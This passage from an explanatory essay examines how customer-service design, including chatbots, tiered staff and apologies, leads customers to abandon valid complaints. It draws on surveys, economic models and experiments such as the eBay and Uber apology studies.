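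The researchers estimated that 19% of chats had closed too early, using a method that learns from a few confirmed cases and many unlabelled chats. Since the system closed 27.3% of all chats automatically, this would mean that most automatic closures cut a customer off. That would be surprising, and the estimate rests on just 96 confirmed cases.

Those customers all returned within an hour and said the system had cut them off, so they may not resemble people who were timed out and never came back.

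The paper also compares ways of predicting in real time whether a chat has ended. The cheapest uses only the times of the messages. In its simplest form, each message at time $T_k$ raises the expected rate of further messages by $\alpha$, and the effect fades at a rate $\beta$:

$$\lambda(t) = \sum_{T_k < t} \alpha e^{-\beta (t - T_k)}$$

This works well for predicting whether anyone will write in the next minute. But the formula gives the same result for a customer who has her refund and one who has given up in frustration if their messages arrived at the same times. A small language model trained on the text of these chats was better than any of the timing models at judging whether the service was complete. Two general-purpose models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, did poorly when given only a written instruction. Both are old by 2026 standards, so a current model might well do better, though it would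 still have only the words that the customer typed.

### People who never complain

Only surveys of the public reach people who had a problem and never contacted the firm.

For the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), Ipsos phoned about 1,000 adults per country in most of the EU in November 2024 and asked about problems with goods or services in the past 12 months. Across the EU, 17% of people had a problem and took action to solve it, and 6% had one and did nothing. For the Australian Treasury's *Australian Consumer Survey 2023* (2023), commissioned by Australia's consumer ministers, Kantar Public surveyed 5,452 people about a two-year period. Of those with a problem, 72% had taken "direct action" to resolve it, down from 82% in 2016.

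The main American series is the National Customer Rage Survey, by Customer Care Measurement & Consulting (CCMC), a consultancy, and Arizona State University. CCMC's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), in which the food company Kraft Heinz also took part, is based on answers from 1,026 people about their most serious problem of the past year. Among households with a problem, 72% had complained.

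| Survey | Had a problem | Of those, took no action |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2024 | 23% in one year | 26% |
| Australian Treasury, 2023 | 61% in two years | 28% (no direct action) |
| CCMC, 2020 | 66% in one year | 28% (did not complain) |

The surveys define and ask about problems differently, so the figures in the first column aren't comparable. Even so, the second column barely varies.

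Britain's figures are similar. The Department for Business and Trade's *Consumer detriment survey 2024* found that about seven in ten UK consumers had had a problem that caused stress, cost money or took up time. Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, says the National Centre for Social Research interviewed more than 6,300 people for the survey. In a review of the evidence on Scotland, it also reports that eight in ten people with such a problem took action, and that half of those who acted got a satisfactory result.

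People also overestimate how readily they will complain. Only 4% of Australians said they would be unlikely to do anything if a business breached their consumer rights, yet 28% of those with a problem had taken no direct action. The Australian Treasury says the expected effort is a significant barrier to complaining. In the EU survey, which allowed more than one reason, people who had done nothing most often said that complaining would take too long (57%) or was unlikely to produce a satisfactory solution (51%), while 41% did not know how or where to complain.

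### Complaints that people start and drop

The 2020 American figures allow a rough estimate of how many people began a complaint and gave up, which none of these surveys measures directly. Of the people who complained, 28% made only one contact, and 43% of these were satisfied. The other 57%, or 16% of all complainants, stopped without being satisfied. Some of them had accepted a tolerable compromise, since CCMC counted people as satisfied only if they were completely satisfied or got more than they asked for. The estimate also leaves out people who gave up after more than one attempt.

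In the same survey, 58% of complainants said they got nothing. They made up about 42% of everyone with a problem, compared with the 28% who never complained. Some firms will have been right to refuse. Still, a firm that wants to find its unresolved grievances should probably start with the people who contacted it.

More recent results are mixed. CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* found that 77% of people had had a problem in the past year and that 68% described complaining as an effort, up from 65% in 2022. But 40% of complainants were completely satisfied or better, up from 32% in 2020 and the highest share in the series. This improvement is more credible because CCMC advises companies on handling complaints and so has an interest in finding a large problem.

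The best-known official account of people getting stuck with bots is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023). The bureau estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. It described customers caught in "doom loops" of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. It also warned that a bank could break the law if its bot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. Because the report drew on complaints from people persistent enough to write to a regulator, it could show that the loops existed but not how many customers gave up without getting help.

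These were mostly simple bots, and a current AI agent is much better at recognising a dispute. In August 2024 the bureau announced plans to act against chatbots that waste customers' time, but it had issued no rule by the time the administration changed in January 2025. California's 15-minute limit goes further than anything the bureau adopted.

### Why people avoid the bot

Some customers give up because they have to go through a bot they don't want to use. In paid online experiments by Kagan, Hathaway and Dada (*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, 2025), participants used the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their expected time. This was mainly because they were reluctant to enter any process with an imperfect first stage and a possible transfer to an expert, which the researchers call gatekeeper aversion. Distrust of algorithms could add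 to this reluctance.

Suppose a bot takes two minutes and solves 60% of problems, while going straight to a person takes ten. Trying the bot first takes 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, so insisting on a person wastes an average of four minutes. But if the bot solves only 19% of problems, the rough success rate for self-service in Gartner's 2023 survey, the average is 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1 minutes. A customer is right to avoid that bot, but she may then avoid better ones too. In the experiments, people used the chatbot more when they knew the average waiting time and what the chatbot could and couldn't do.

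Bad experiences with chatbots seem to have a lasting effect. Gartner found in 2026 that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after one. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Eric Keller calls this a "leaky bucket", meaning that one failure can put a customer off even as the bot improves. When Gartner asked people unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human agent.

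The 27% measures what customers say they will do, and the Australian survey gives reason to doubt such statements. Someone who swears off chatbots may use one next month because the firm offers nothing else. The figure also doesn't show a change since Gartner (2023) reported that 25% of recent chatbot users would use the same bot again. That survey put the question to people with good experiences as well as bad ones, and only about 40 of its 497 respondents had used a chatbot at all.

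### Who gives up

Older people, disabled people, people on low incomes and people less fluent in the firm's language may give up more often, but the evidence is thin, even for income, where it is clearest. Consumer Scotland finds that the groups most likely to suffer consumer problems are often the least likely to act on them, and that people who can least afford a problem seem most at risk of having one. In the 2025 rage survey, complainants who described themselves as upper class were nearly twice as satisfied with the outcome as everyone else. The survey had 1,000 respondents, so this group must have been small, and CCMC doesn't know whether they complain more effectively or get better treatment.

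The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bots may serve people with limited English badly. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many of them gave up. Surveys often include too few people from the groups of interest. The Australian survey found no significant differences in the warranty problems of First Nations consumers, but only nine of them had reported one.

The data on people leaving chats also isn't linked to data about who they are. The food delivery chats had no customer identifiers, so the researchers couldn't tell who came back or how old they were. The public surveys record age and income, but not actual departures from chats. A bank or a tax office could link the two because it knows a lot about its customers, but for now it is a reasonable guess that bots drive away old or disabled people in particular.

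### Trivial problems and problems solved elsewhere

A defender of deflection can reply that most people who leave quietly had a trivial problem or solved it some other way. Some evidence supports this. In the EU survey, 45% of those who did nothing said the sums involved were too small. Castellanos and colleagues describe customers who leave the chat and get their answer by phone. Gartner found that customers use outside AI tools more often than companies' own chatbots, so some who leave the chat presumably get their answers from ChatGPT.

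An outside tool is a good substitute when the customer needs information, such as how to restart a router or what a line on the bill means. It can also help her write a complaint about the $40, but only the phone company can refund the money. "Solved elsewhere" is therefore a better explanation for abandoned service requests than for abandoned claims.

Trivial problems don't fully explain the silence either. The American survey asked about each household's most serious problem of the year, and 28% still hadn't complained. According to AZ Big Media, 45% of people with a problem in the 2025 survey had lost money, $1,008 on average. At the telecoms firm, the customers who left silently had typically written that they needed a solution urgently. Some may have phoned instead because they were in a hurry, but the urgency suggests that most of them cared about the problem.

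A firm could estimate what share of its silent leavers had an unsolved problem by calling some of them back. If it called a random sample of 200 and they all answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. At Gartner's median cost for a human contact, the calls would cost $2,700.

Even for the 45% who said the sums were too small, the complaints process was part of the reason they didn't pursue a complaint. Most people would claim back a $40 overcharge if it took one click, but it isn't worth an afternoon on hold.

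## How effort deters valid claims

Hassle costs are the time, effort and irritation involved in pursuing a claim. A customer who spends an afternoon on hold over a $40 refund bears these costs whether or not she gets the money.

A customer who gives up halfway through a claim has no decision to appeal. If somebody at the firm had heard the claim and refused it, she would have a record to take to an ombudsman.

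Delay and fraud checks are harder to separate from hassle. Complaints arrive at random, so some queues are unavoidable, as the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu acknowledge in *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019). A five-day wait for a refund is little trouble for a customer who can forget about it in the meantime. Sending a photo of the cracked kettle takes her some effort, but it also helps the shop tell a true claim from a false one. Describing the crack to three employees in turn takes effort without helping the shop check the claim. Dukes and Zhu argue that some firms may profit from creating hassles even where avoiding them would cost nothing. That suggests testing any obstacle by asking whether the firm would keep it if removing it were free.

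### When a claim is worth pursuing

Write *q* for the customer's chance of success, *R* for the sum at stake and *c* for her hassle cost. If she weighs these up, she persists when

$$q \times R > c$$

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a valid claim for $40. The shop wrongly rejects one in five of the claims it receives, so pursuing a claim is worth an average of 0.8 × $40 = $32 before counting the hassle. Measured in dollars, that hassle is spread evenly across customers from $0 to $50. The 64% of customers whose hassle is below $32 persist. Of those 640 customers, 512 succeed, and the shop pays out $20,480.

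Now the shop adds $10 of hassle for every customer. *Sludge and Ordeals*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019), values time spent on federal paperwork at a round $20 an hour. At that rate, $10 is half an hour on hold. Only the 44% of customers whose original hassle cost was below $22 still persist. The shop pays 352 of them a total of $14,080 and saves $6,400.

The company hasn't changed its refund policy, but its records look better because it now refuses 88 valid claims instead of 128. Customers' total hassle also falls, from $10,240 to $9,240, because 200 people have stopped trying. A manager who tracked customers' hours on hold would see an improvement.

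The extra hassle has very different effects on small and large claims:

| Refund due | Share who persist | Share who persist with $10 more hassle |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 16% | 0% |
| $40 | 64% | 44% |
| $100 | 100% | 100% |

A firm can therefore properly compensate everyone with a serious loss, who would be the most determined to complain, and still keep a great deal of money from the many small claims that customers don't pursue.

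Customers decide whether to pursue a claim based on the chance of success they expect. If they think the shop pays half of such claims, when it really pays 80%, the claim is worth only $20 to them and 40% persist. This lowers the share who persist by more than the extra half hour does. Such pessimism is common. About half of the Europeans who did nothing about a consumer problem thought a satisfactory solution was unlikely.

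### People who mean to claim and never do

The rule assumes that anyone who decides to claim goes through with it. Sunstein describes an experiment by Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler that casts doubt on this. Participants could get money by mailing in a form within 30 days, much like a shopper claiming a rebate. They put their chance of doing so at about 80%, but only 31% did.

Tasoff and Letzler tried three remedies on different groups. They told one group that fewer than a third of similar people had sent in the form, and they sent a second group two reminders. Neither remedy changed what people did. For a third group, they dropped the requirement to print and sign a certification page, and the share who claimed rose to about 54%. People in every group still put their chance of claiming at about 80%.

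Having to print and sign a single page stopped nearly a quarter of these people from collecting money they had expected to collect. The effort was probably small compared with the value of the payment. Sunstein attributes this to inertia and procrastination. If he is right, the refund example understates deterrence, because some of the 640 customers who ought to persist will never get around to submitting the form.

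Firms can profit from this optimism before anything goes wrong. In a passage that Rodemeier quotes, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler calls a rebate that few people redeem "buy bait". It attracts buyers who expect to claim it but costs the seller little. A generous money-back guarantee with a tedious claims process could work the same way.

### Why a firm might put a powerless employee first

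*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm with two levels of staff handling complaints that vary in seriousness, some of them illegitimate. A first-level agent hears every complaint but can pay only up to a limit. A customer who wants more must escalate to a manager, which means more hassle for her. In an earlier version of the model, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), the firm minimises its payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints, so deterrence doesn't depend on cheating anyone who persists.

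A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how the limit works. Every customer has a valid claim worth *V*. The first-level agent offers *L*, and a manager will pay the rest to anyone who escalates. Escalating costs customers between $0 and $50, again spread evenly, so the share who bother is (*V* − *L*)/50. The average payout per claim is

$$L + \frac{(V - L)^2}{50}$$

For the $40 kettle, an agent who can pay in full costs the shop $40 a claim. An agent who can pay nothing costs it $32, because a fifth of customers give up. The cheapest limit is $15, which costs the shop $27.50 a claim, because half the customers accept the $15 and drop the claim while the others pursue the remaining $25. A small offer saves the shop more than offering nothing because customers then have less to gain by continuing.

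The same calculation explains Dukes's finding that the firm gives first-level agents more authority over expensive products. The best limit is always $25 below the full claim, so it is $15 for a $40 kettle and $375 for a $400 television. A customer who is $400 short will escalate whatever the first agent does.

The other result is that tiers save a firm money only if customers find escalating troublesome enough. If each escalation uses $13.50 of a manager's time, the shop saves nothing by holding back money unless some customers would give up more than $13.50 to avoid escalating. A firm whose customers can reach a manager with one click might as well let the first agent pay them.

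Competition changes the result because an unhappy customer can leave. The shop saves $25 when a customer settles for $15, but if she then takes $30 of future profit to a rival, it would have been better off paying her in full. In *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) therefore expect more tiering where competition is weak, and point to airlines, cable companies and internet providers. Firms that need customers to stay for years should have flatter structures and pay more compensation, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota, but they will probably raise prices to cover it. A customer might reasonably prefer a cheaper product with a worse complaints line if she knows what she is buying. The rebate experiment suggests she will overestimate how often she would use a better complaints line.

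Customers who pay higher prices do not always get better redress. Dukes finds that prices and profits rise with customers' hassle costs. Zhu told the university that a firm whose customers seldom complain could raise its prices, lower its quality and give its first-level staff even less discretion.

### A chatbot as the first tier

Dukes and Zhu already described phone menus and chatbots as first-level agents in 2019. A caller who must work through a menu before asking for a refund faces the same kind of hassle as one who must argue with a junior employee. A bot is cheaper than the employee and has no sympathy for a caller to appeal to.

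Dada and colleagues give the best-developed account of how a bot changes customer service design. In their model, a gatekeeper tries a list of solutions and then transfers the customer to an expert. A human gatekeeper who keeps trying makes other customers wait, so the best policy depends on the queue. In simulations with room for six people to wait, transferring customers whenever three or more were waiting earned nearly as much as the best policy. A bot has no queue and its time costs almost nothing, so the firm does best to let it try everything it can before transferring anyone.

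Adding a bot can benefit customers who make service requests. In one worked example, a firm without a bot earns the most, 1.70 per period, with three human gatekeepers who pass a customer on as soon as their first attempt fails. Adding a bot that solves about 30% of requests raises profit to 2.40. If the human gatekeepers then work on every problem until it is solved, profit rises to 2.70 because better service attracts more customers. Using two gatekeepers instead of three raises it further to 2.82.

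The result depends on each attempt having some chance of success. Suppose the customer wants a refund and the bot can't grant one. It can still ask whether she has tried descaling the kettle, offer a help article and request the order number again. None of these can get her the money, but each takes up her time. Another attempt still costs the firm almost nothing, so it has as much reason as before to let the bot exhaust its list. If each attempt uses up $2 worth of the customer's patience, five attempts add the $10 that cut persistence from 64% to 44%. A cold transfer then adds to her burden because she has to explain everything again.

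An AI agent that can issue refunds has the opposite effect. If it removed all the hassle, all 1,000 customers in the refund example would claim, 800 would succeed and the shop would pay $32,000. That is 56% more than before, with the same policy and the same customers. A shop that replaces a tiresome phone line with a good agent should expect an increase like this. It can offset some of the increase by lowering the agent's refund limit, which serves the same function as *L* above.

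Software can also choose whom to transfer. According to Dukes and Zhu, some systems judge a caller's anger from the tone and pace of her voice and transfer her to an experienced employee if she seems likely to leave the company. In the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), Zhu described cases in which callers got through only when they were "about to explode". These are anecdotes, and transferring a frustrated customer is also decent service, as Intercom's Fin does by default. But if a system transfers only angry people, customers learn to be angry, and those who stay polite about the same problem get less help.

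### Whether effort screens out weak claims

There is a respectable argument for requiring effort from people who claim a benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied ordeals, such as waiting in line, which they define as "deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". In their example, which Eyal and Herlitz quote in an article on ordeals in healthcare, one person would gain 100 units of welfare from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces each claimant's welfare by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. The government saves the money for people who need it more, without having to find out who they are.

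Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, still defends ordeals for healthcare. When insurance or the state pays most of the bill, patients use care that does them little good, and having to wait discourages such use. Sunstein adds that requiring time instead of money has the advantage of not favouring the rich, though it does favour people with time to spare.

The argument fits refunds badly. A clinic with too few appointments has to turn some people away, so it makes sense to see the sickest first. But a shop that sold two customers faulty goods owes money to both. The customer owed $10 gains less from a refund than the one owed $100, but her claim is just as good. An ordeal that sorts customers by how much they gain will mostly sort them by the price of what they bought.

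Extra effort also deters false claims, but in this example the shop saves more by deterring valid ones. Suppose that 1,000 people try false claims alongside the 1,000 valid ones, which is a very pessimistic assumption. The shop detects most false claims, so each has a 20% chance of winning the $40 refund and is worth $8 on average. At the original level of hassle, 160 of these people persist and 32 collect the refund. With $10 more hassle, none do. The shop saves $1,280 in false refunds, and up to $2,160 in staff time if each false claim would have taken a human contact to examine. It also saves the $6,400 it would have paid to honest customers.

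This screening works only because the shop can usually spot a false claim once it looks. If liars had the same 80% chance of success as honest customers, the extra hassle would deter both groups at the same rate. Practised liars may be deterred less, because they know what to say.

In a better example of useful effort from Dukes and Zhu, a retailer makes a customer bring in her laptop to prove that it is defective. The trip deters people, but the inspection also catches anyone who is lying. Most of the screening comes from the inspection, so a shop that offered to collect the laptop would screen claims nearly as well with much less hassle for the customer.

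The refund example also shows which customers effort deters when all of them have the same cracked kettle and an equally good claim. Half of the 1,000 customers have hassle costs below $25, and the other half have costs above that. At first, everyone in the low-hassle half persists, as do 28% of the others. After the shop adds $10 of hassle, 88% of the low-hassle half persist and none of the others do. The low-hassle half presumably includes people with free afternoons, office jobs where they can sit on hold, fluent English and some experience of complaining.

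It isn't certain which real customers fall into which half. Dukes and Zhu suggest that older people find online complaints harder and that women get more annoyed by bad service. They also cite US Federal Trade Commission research finding that Black and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated whites. If these groups have higher hassle costs, the model implies that tiering pays them less on average, even though nobody at the firm considers who is calling. There is little evidence on who abandons complaints, so the size of any such gap is a guess.

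Welfare programmes offer some evidence on whether ordeals select the right people. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* (Alatas and colleagues, 2013), a study of a cash programme in 400 Indonesian villages, argues that the answer is ambiguous in theory. An hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost wages, but it may hurt a poor person more. A small application burden can still improve targeting if people who don't qualify know they will probably fail, which again relies on an accurate check at the end. Sunstein is more pessimistic. He calls paperwork a crude way to target aid and writes that ordeals sometimes screen out the people with the greatest need.

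How many false claims a firm should accept to pay the valid ones depends partly on values. Sunstein discusses people who would accept almost no improper payments, even if many eligible people then went without. Few members of the public seem to agree. In a pilot survey that Sunstein and Gosset (2020) report in *Optimal Sludge?*, a large majority would let some ineligible people receive benefits if that was necessary to reach the eligible, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high. The survey covered public benefits, and shareholders may feel differently about refunds. Still, in the example with equal numbers of honest and dishonest claimants, the extra hassle stops 32 improper refunds and 160 proper ones.

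### Design or neglect

Thaler popularised the name "sludge" for obstacles like these. A "nudge" is a change in how a firm or government presents a choice that makes a good decision easier. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he used "sludge" to mean "nudging for evil". He told Quartz that its two defining features are "Friction and bad intentions."

Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on *Nudge*, leaves intent out of his definitions of sludge. *Sludge and Ordeals* uses the word for any friction, good or bad, that people meet on the way to something they want. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) narrows it to "excessive or unjustified frictions", which still doesn't require anybody to have meant harm. To apply Thaler's definition, one would need to know why a firm built its complaints line the way it did.

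From 2015, Dukes and Zhu examined over a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and interviewed call-centre managers. Most of the companies had at least two levels of staff. The most telling case was an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products. Its first-level agents could send a replacement or look up an order, but they could not offer any refund. A caller who insisted on one had to ring the American headquarters during business hours. Dukes and Zhu write that this design relies on some customers being unwilling to make the second call.

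That is Dukes and Zhu's interpretation, and it is reasonable, but *Why is customer service so bad?* quotes no manager who gave deterrence as the reason for the rule. A company might also adopt such a rule because it hesitates to let a contractor's staff on another continent hand out its money. The research can't show how common deliberate deterrence is, because Dukes and Zhu relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries, according to the Star Tribune. A summary by USC, Dukes's university, attributes the practice only to "a subset of companies".

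Amas Tenumah, a former customer-care consultant, says that companies deliberately build in friction to keep costs down, according to Barrett (2024) in *Customer service should repair trust in a brand*. He doesn't separate staff costs from refund costs, though, and a firm could want to save on staff without intending to avoid refunds. Sunstein cites cases collected by the British charity Citizens Advice in which nine out of ten people who tried to cancel a subscription were initially refused. It is hard to see that as an accident. But these people had gone to a charity for help, so they may not be typical customers, and the firms refused them openly rather than deterring them through friction.

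The structure of a call centre is weak evidence by itself that a firm means to deter claims. A cheap first tier with limited powers is profitable in Dukes and Zhu's model because it deters claims, but in Dada and colleagues' model, where nobody gives up, it is profitable only because it saves the experts' time. A firm could adopt the arrangement to save time and still profit from the claims it deters. Airlines and cable companies have the poor reputations that Dukes and Zhu would expect, but the reason might be that firms with captive customers don't bother to spend money on service.

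Neglect is also plausible because people are bad at predicting the effects of small obstacles. Tasoff and Letzler's participants couldn't foresee that they would fail to mail a form, and Sunstein thinks even specialists can be surprised when a promising remedy has no effect. A manager who adds a question to a form probably doesn't realize that it will stop a fifth of claimants.

A team can also end up with such obstacles without looking for them. Suppose a firm gives its chatbot team one target, the deflection rate. Of every 1,000 contacts, 800 are service requests and 200 are valid $40 refund claims that only a human agent can pay. The current bot solves half the service requests and passes the rest to staff. Of the claimants, 128 persist until they reach a person and 72 give up. The bot therefore deflects 472 contacts (400 solved requests and 72 abandoned claims), or 47.2%.

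The team tests a version that asks a few more questions before it transfers anyone. The questions are polite and relevant, and the bot now solves 52% of service requests. But the questions also add $10 of hassle for claimants, and only 88 of them now get through. Deflection rises to 52.8%, and the team adopts the new version. Of the 56 extra contacts it deflects, 16 are from customers whose problems were solved and 40 are from customers who gave up on money the firm owes them. The team can report real improvements, and the savings on refunds appear in another department's budget.

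The team tests another change each month and keeps whichever version scores higher. A claimant who gives up raises the score as much as one whose problem is solved. The team is acting as an optimiser, meaning any person, firm or program that searches for whatever raises a given score. A program that generated and tested the versions automatically would reach the same result sooner. The team can end up deterring claimants without anyone wanting fewer refunds or knowing that claimants are among the people leaving.

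This isn't sludge by Thaler's definition, because the team had no bad intentions, but it is by Sunstein's. The customer loses $40 either way, so the distinction matters more for what might fix the problem. A firm that has deterred claims by accident may well stop once someone reports the number of valid claims paid alongside the deflection rate. Reporting that number is less likely to change a firm that did it on purpose, because the firm already knows the number or has deliberately avoided learning it.

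## Calming a complainant without a remedy

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle reaches an agent who listens to the whole story, agrees that it must have been maddening and says the shop takes packaging very seriously. She feels better, thanks the agent and drops the matter, though she still has a cracked kettle and no refund. This is pacification, which means getting someone to stop complaining by changing their mood or beliefs, without providing redress.

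A customer deterred by hassle still wants to complain. She thinks the shop owes her $40 and would claim it if that took one click. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, she has stopped claiming but still blames the shop. A pacified customer has stopped blaming the shop, or no longer minds enough to say anything.

| How the complaint ended | Did the shop put a wrong right? | Does she still want to complain? |
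|---|---|---|
| Redress | Yes | No |
| Honest explanation that the claim is baseless | There was no wrong | No |
| Deterrence | No | Yes |
| Pacification | No | No |

The word "beliefs" in the definition needs careful reading. If the agent persuades a complainant that the shop never pays such claims, she may give up while still wanting the money. This is deterrence, because it lowers her expected chance of success without changing her grievance.

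Pacification is harder to detect than deterrence. Hiding the button lowered the shop's satisfaction score, but pacified customers give good ratings. They also say yes when the software asks if it solved their problem, so their cases can count as confirmed resolutions. The shop would have to record remedies to see that these customers got nothing. Pacification can also save as much money as deterrence. In the refund example, a soothing reply that persuaded 31% of the 640 claimants to drop their claims would save the shop as much as the extra $10 of hassle did.

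There is probably nothing wrong with this if the customer leaves happy, knows she could have the $40 and would rather forget about it. But if she believes the shop has settled the matter when it hasn't, she never chose to let it go. The shop also misses a chance to learn that its packaging doesn't work.

### Hard cases

Sometimes an apology is the remedy. If an employee was rude to a customer and she wants the shop to say sorry, a sincere apology is redress. If she also wants $40 for the kettle, the apology settles only one of her two complaints.

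Now suppose she cracked the kettle herself by putting it on a lit stove. The agent explains that the guarantee doesn't cover this, and she accepts it. The explanation isn't pacification, because the shop had no wrong to redress. The same words would be pacification if the crack came from the factory, so we can't tell which it is from the transcript unless we know how the kettle cracked. Checking only whether the agent told the truth isn't enough either, because a true story about an overworked warehouse could win her sympathy and lead her to drop a valid claim.

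A broken promise is harder to classify. Suppose an agent tells a customer that her refund will arrive in five days, and believes it, but the payment fails. She stopped complaining because of a statement that turned out to be false, and she still has no refund. The definition doesn't require intent, so this becomes pacification once the refund is overdue, as it does when an AI agent promises a refund and never issues it. The customer will often notice and complain again, so this kind of pacification may not last long.

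Finally, the shop might refund her $40 and keep using the same packaging. She has had redress, and the other buyers haven't complained yet, so nobody has pacified them. But some people complain mainly to stop the same thing from happening to anyone else. If she did, and the money made her drop that demand, then part of her grievance went quiet without a remedy, which wouldn't show up in a record of refunds.

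### An apology in exchange for a bad rating

The experiment closest to pure pacification took place on the German eBay site. In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month there. eBay then let a buyer and seller agree to cancel a rating, and the firm would lose an official certificate if its positive ratings fell below 98%. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the firm asked all 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating to withdraw it. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to an email with an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5.

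Of the customers who got an apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5, even though the average purchase was €23.20. Customers who had paid more were less willing to withdraw for money, but the purchase price made no significant difference to how customers responded to the apology.

This result is striking, and withdrawing a rating means taking back a complaint. But no group was simply asked to withdraw their ratings, so nobody knows how many customers would have done so without an apology. The apology also came with an explanation, for example that a manufacturer had sent the wrong goods, which may have persuaded some customers that the firm wasn't to blame. If the explanation was true, part of the effect came from honestly telling customers what had happened. The offers of money contained no apology and asked customers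 to send their bank details, an extra step that may explain some of the gap.

The money may also have looked like a bribe. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a polite explanation with an apology works better than a blunt offer to buy a rating, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abeler and colleagues also point out that the apology was less likely to work in this setting because it came by email from a large firm with an obvious motive.

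### Apologies for late rides at Uber

A much larger experiment found almost the opposite. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets in 2017. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that was among the latest 5% in their city, which generally meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes later than Uber had estimated. An hour later, each rider got one of seven emails, or none if in the control group. Three emails apologised in different words, three added a $5 coupon to those apologies, and one offered only the coupon. The researchers then tracked riders' spending for 84 days.

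The theory behind the experiment treats an apology as a signal. A customer doesn't know whether a ride was late because the firm is bad or because of traffic. If firms can apologise without losing anything, good and bad ones will all do it, and a sensible customer will learn nothing from it. An apology should therefore work only if it exposes the firm to some loss. The firm can spend money on it, or commit to doing better, which makes the next failure more damaging.

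In the raw data, riders who got the basic apology spent $45.86 over the next week, against $45.42 in the control group. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, none of the apologies sent without a coupon had a significant effect. By day 84, riders who got an apology without a coupon were spending between 0.6% and 1.4% less than the control group, depending on the message, and the combined effect was significantly negative. The coupon raised first-week spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its cost, and worked equally well with the basic apology and with no apology.

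Some riders had further late trips, and the researchers randomly varied whether they got further apologies. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. Riders who got a third apology spent less than riders who also had three late trips but got only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think an apology works as a promise, so a rider who has heard it before holds the next late trip against the company more.

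Only about 30% of riders opened the emails, so even if an apology raised spending by a few per cent among those who read it, the effect might not show up clearly in the results. The later harm among readers could also be larger than 1%. An experiment at Via, another ride company, also found that an apology without a coupon had no significant effect, so Uber's result probably wasn't due to chance.

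It's less clear what the result means for complaints. Most of these riders presumably hadn't complained, and the outcomes measured were spending, trips and tips. A rider can stop being angry and still take the bus next time, or complain bitterly and keep using Uber because she has no car. Halperin and colleagues suggest that the eBay apology did better partly because changing a rating requires almost nothing of the customer. That seems right. Dropping a complaint also requires nothing of the customer, and even saves effort, so words may be enough to stop a complaint even when they can't win back a sale.

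### Friendly chatbots and angry customers

Calming customers would be most useful to a firm when they are angry. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that giving a chatbot a human name and face backfired with angry customers. The chatbots in the study are now outdated, because they mostly followed scripts and offered drop-down menus, but the findings about customers' psychology may hold up better.

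In one of the paper's experiments, 197 people imagined they had bought a broken camera and then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had an avatar and spoke in the first person. Some read a version of the story meant to make them angry, with long holds and repeated transfers. The angry group gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain bot 2.58. The other group rated the two about equally. In a similar study with a sad story, participants rated the humanlike bot higher, at 2.53 stars to 1.90.

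Disappointment seems to explain this. People expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot, but Jamie performed no better, and angry people punished the company for it. In another experiment, angry participants judged the company more harshly after talking to Jamie than after talking to the plain bot, but only when the bot left their questions unanswered. That comparison rests on a marginally significant result, and the questions were service requests about a camera's features and delivery date, not complaints about a refused claim.

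The paper also includes data from 461,689 real chats with a telecoms company's bot in 2016 and 2017. Angry customers who called the bot by its name gave lower ratings, but customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, and using the name is a rough sign of how human the bot seemed. None of the studies counted complaints, but they give a reason to doubt that warmth alone calms angry people, at least when the bot can't help them. A current AI agent can meet higher expectations, so it should disappoint customers less when it has the power to solve the problem. If the firm hasn't given it that power, it may be more disappointing than Jamie, because it sounds much more capable.

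### Voice AI in a call centre

Unlike the experiments above, one older study did measure complaints to a company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, examined what happened when a large telecoms company replaced its phone menus with a system that understood speech. Complaints fell and stayed down. Callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a human more often, but both increases were temporary. (In the 2020 working paper, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, the researchers had found no significant rise in demand for humans.)

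The reduction in complaints was larger for older customers, women and people with a lot of experience of the old menus. For simple requests, complaints fell among both new and experienced users, while for complex requests the benefit came as customers learned to use the system.

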